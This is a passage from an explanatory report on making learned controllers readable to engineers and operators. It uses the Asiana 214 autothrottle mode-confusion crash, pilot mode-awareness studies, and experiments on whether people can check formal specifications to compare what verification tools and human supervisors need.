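Direct training was clearly better on the first two tasks, although its tree was still far behind the network on the lunar lander. Extraction was just as good on the mountain car, and it improves with larger trees. VIPER's half-cheetah tree came within about 4 percent of its network, but it was more than 30 times the size of even the depth-8 trees. Direct training is probably the better choice for an engineer who wants a tree small enough to read, while extraction makes more sense if only software has to analyse the tree.

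Nobody seems to have published an equivalent comparison for controllers with stored modes. The closest evidence favours extraction, unlike the evidence for trees. Koul and colleagues report that they couldn't train good Atari players with discrete memory from scratch, but that extraction worked well on four of the six games. Adaptive teaching, used for the parking machine, also learns from a teacher but fixes the student's form first, so it doesn't settle the question either.

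The parking task would be a good test of whether to train a state machine directly or extract it from a trained network. One group of controllers would be trained from the start as state machines with four modes. The other would be state machines of the same size and form, extracted from freely trained recurrent networks. Both groups should get the same amount of simulated driving, including the driving used to train the networks. Each group would need a few hundred runs, because fully reliable parking machines were rare in the 2025 experiment. The experimenters should then repeat the test with eight and sixteen modes, since the results for trees suggest that the better method depends on size. They should measure success in tighter gaps and how often each extracted machine's actions differ from its network's, and try to prove that the car never hits the neighbouring cars.

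## Aircraft autopilots: explicit modes that people still misread

Most of the designs so far aim to give a learned controller modes that people can read. Airliner autopilots have had such modes for decades. Engineers wrote the modes and switching rules by hand, and a display in front of each pilot names the active modes, but pilots still lose track of them. Autopilots are therefore a good test of whether explicit modes are enough for the people who supervise a system.

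### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of a runway in San Francisco, in good visibility. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

A trainee captain was flying. The captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a first officer was observing. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down at the right angle was out of service, and five nautical miles from the runway the aircraft was about 400 feet too high.

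The autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, each had their own mode. The autopilot was holding a set rate of descent. The autothrottle was in speed mode (SPD), in which it moves the thrust levers to keep the airspeed the pilots selected.

To descend faster, the trainee selected "flight level change", which takes the aircraft to a selected altitude. But he had already set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft, then at about 1,550 feet, began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not move the levers.

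Albright, in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reproduces the investigators' timeline, which gives the following sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Autothrottle mode | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | Trainee selects flight level change | SPD changes to THR (thrust) | 172 |
| 77 | Thrust levers reach idle | THR changes to HOLD | 165–169 |
| 35 | Aircraft passes 500 feet | HOLD | 137, the selected speed |
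| 19 | Aircraft passes 219 feet | HOLD | 122 |
| 11 | Caution alert sounds at 124 feet | HOLD | 114 |
| 7 | Instructor pushes the levers forward | HOLD, then THR | About 110 |
| 0 | Impact | THR | 106 |

The crew almost took the autothrottle out of HOLD by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, which shows how to steer, and Asiana crews had an informal habit of turning both off on a visual approach and then turning one back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode. On this approach the instructor turned off only the trainee's, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD.

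### What the crew saw and believed

When the autothrottle entered HOLD, the word HOLD replaced THR on both pilots' displays and stayed there, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds. None of the three pilots noticed the change. According to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), the trainee selected flight level change without calling it out while the instructor was busy with the flaps.

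Reading the display might not have helped the trainee much. He told investigators that the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed while it was on, and would take over again once he let go of the levers. When investigators asked other Asiana instructors what would happen after the same actions, one thought the autothrottle would stay in speed mode, another did not know, and two correctly answered HOLD.

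The trainee's belief also matched what the aircraft did for the first 42 seconds. The aircraft was flying faster than the selected speed, so an autothrottle in speed mode would also have left the levers at idle. The difference became visible only when the airspeed fell to the selected 137 knots and the levers did not move. The aircraft was then 35 seconds from impact, and tests showed that the crew had to abandon the landing at least 11 seconds before impact to avoid the crash. They therefore had about 24 seconds to notice the problem and react.

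Roger Cox, one of the investigators, explains that HOLD exists so that pilots can adjust thrust temporarily by just moving the levers, whereas in older models they had to disengage the autothrottle first. But HOLD interacts badly with another feature, which engages the autothrottle automatically if the aircraft gets too slow. This protection works when the autothrottle is disconnected but not when it is connected and in HOLD, according to an account by a member of the safety board, published by Informa Markets. A pilot could reasonably expect the opposite.

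### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB listed the crew's handling of the descent first in its statement of probable cause, followed by the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. Fatigue contributed. The airspeed was displayed throughout, so the crew could have caught the problem without understanding HOLD. But people check a value less often when they believe a machine is controlling it.

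The investigators also blamed the automation's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require improved 777 training, review how the aircraft controls airspeed, and develop guidance for more intuitive autopilot interfaces. It also called for design requirements for low-energy alerts suited to the phase of flight, because the existing alert was designed for cruise and came too late.

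Robert Sumwalt, a board member, argued in a separate statement that misunderstandings of this system were fairly common. In 2010, an FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed when a Boeing 787's similar autothrottle did not maintain speed in HOLD mode. If a pilot with that much experience did not expect this, telling pilots to pay closer attention to the display is probably not enough.

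### Mode awareness in the simulator

Sarter and Woods (1993) had described this kind of problem twenty years earlier in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. They define mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. This is harder than knowing the name of the current mode, especially when the system can change modes without a command.

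In an initial survey about the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, 45 percent of the 135 pilots who replied agreed that it still had modes and features they did not understand. Only 15 percent of the pilots contacted replied, and those who had had trouble may have been more likely to do so. The pilots' descriptions of specific incidents are more informative. They include 28 reports of surprise at mode changes that nobody had commanded, such as when the autopilot stops holding a selected rate of climb to keep the airspeed within safe limits.

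Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots individually in a simulator, on an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with the automation, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built unusual events into the flight and asked the pilots questions during it, including what they expected the display to show next.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of several routine tasks, such as changing the route. The unusual situations went much worse:

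- Sixteen of the 20 left out a necessary step when describing how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it.
- Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals. Only three knew all three ways.
- Five correctly named both of the main autothrottle indications they would see during takeoff.
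- When the signal for the descent path failed, some took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where its indications had disappeared.

The takeoff mistake is the reverse of the one on Asiana flight 214. The pilots in the simulator expected the levers to stay where they put them, when the autothrottle would have moved them, while the Asiana trainee expected the autothrottle to move the levers and it didn't. Pilots can't safely rely on one rule of thumb, because whether the autothrottle takes over again after they move the levers depends on the mode.

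Sarter and Woods chose situations likely to expose gaps in pilots' knowledge, so their results don't give an error rate for ordinary flights. One participant remarked afterward, "I never knew that I did not know this." Such gaps can survive years of experience because pilots can usually get by with a few familiar modes.

The automation in this study is old, but the problem persists. In a later review, *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter names poor feedback and inadequate mental models as the main contributors to mode errors. Barshi cites work from 1989 to 2024 in which operators struggle to supervise automation.

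### Can people check a formal specification?

Pilots have to read modes quickly while doing other things. An engineer reviewing a controller at a desk has more time and can study its exact rules. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people study such rules when they are written in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what a system's measurements must do over time.

The 62 participants judged plans for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, an agent had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into an opponent. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

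Suppose a specification requires the agent to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps, to be at home at some point in the first 40, and never to touch an opponent. An agent that starts at home could satisfy this specification without winning, even though the specification looks right. It has already met the second requirement, so it could walk to the flag and stay there.

The average score was 45 percent. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants leaned toward "valid". When a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right, which is the worse kind of mistake in a safety review. They may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

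Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. People preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. The result for trees is especially relevant because researchers often extract decision trees from networks on the grounds that people can read them.

Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, although the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when wrong as when right. The participants had only brief practice, and engineers who check specifications for a living might do better. But training doesn't remove the bias. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which studied students and researchers who already knew a related logic. These participants were more accurate on an easier task, judging whether a single run satisfied a formula, but they too had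 more trouble when the answer was no.

The experiment did not cover state machines, so it doesn't show that people would misjudge the parking machine. But whether that machine ever hits a neighbouring car is the same type of question, since it concerns every possible run. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. Many claims about programmatic policies are also untested in this way.

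### Robots that display their state

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) gives the example requirement that a robot "shall notify the human operator of mode changes of any safety-critical operations". The 777 arguably met this requirement, since the word HOLD appeared in a green box in front of both pilots. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* recommends more than notification, including a permanent indication of the mode and an explanation of its goals and priorities. A display that included the goal might have shown "not controlling speed" instead of HOLD.

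There is still little experimental evidence about which displays work. *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (2026) compared home robots that hid what they were doing with robots that reported their full state in real time. Tasks took about as long overall with both, but they started later when the robot reported its state, because confirming the request took extra exchanges. The study tested only these two extremes, so it doesn't show how much information is enough.

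*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) studies robots that combine a person's commands with their own estimate of what the person wants. It keeps the controller the same and varies how the robot presents its internal state and in how much detail. This is a good way to separate the effect of the display from the effect of a better controller.

Neither study appears to test whether people can predict when a learned controller will change modes. Researchers could adapt the method of Sarter and Woods by pausing a robot at different points and asking people which mode it is in, what it will do next and what would make it switch. They should include rare situations, because most of the pilots' misunderstandings did not show in routine ones. They should also score people's predictions rather than ask which display they like, because Siu's participants preferred a format that did not make them more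 accurate.

### What a verification tool needs and what an operator needs

A verification tool needs a finite set of modes, exact switching conditions and access to all of the controller's memory. Exceptions and badly chosen names cause it no trouble, so it could easily handle HOLD. If engineers had used one to check whether the 777's autothrottle, while on, always keeps the aircraft above a minimum speed, it could have returned a counterexample much like flight 214. But someone would first have had to write down that pilots expected this, and they would not have found that expectation in the autothrottle's own rules.

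Operators need few modes, mode changes that are easy to notice, and behaviour that matches each mode's name. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to operators misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and being unable to predict what comes next. A better display mainly helps with the first problem. The other two depend more on how the modes work.

Some design choices help both the tool that checks a controller and the person who operates it. Having fewer modes gives the tool fewer cases to check and the operator less to learn. It also helps both if a mode's behaviour doesn't depend on a setting somewhere else, as flight level change depended on the selected altitude. Rules that prevent rapid switching, such as the rover's extra distance before its network regains control, reduce the branches the tool has to check and the changes the operator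 has to follow.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people sample runs alongside a specification. A tool's counterexamples could serve as these samples, because they are runs that people tend to overlook.

Other choices help one audience at the expense of the other.

| Design choice | Effect on verification | Effect on the operator | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a mode into many smaller ones | Each piece is easier to analyse | Too many modes to follow | Display a few groups, as the 45 ACAS Xu networks still give only five advisories |
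| Switch automatically to prevent danger | Can support a safety guarantee | Mode changes without a command | Use one fixed, familiar response, as Auto GCAS does |
| Give each mode its own exceptions | Adds a few exact conditions | Easy to forget when busy | Make protections work the same way in every mode |

Grouping modes for display works only if they behave alike in the ways that matter to the operator. A display that combined SPD and HOLD under "autothrottle on" would be simpler, but it would hide the difference the crew of flight 214 needed to see.

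If a network controls what happens within a mode, retraining can also make the mode's name misleading. After every retraining, engineers could recheck a property of each mode, such as never speeding up while yielding. This would give the operator a reason to trust the name.
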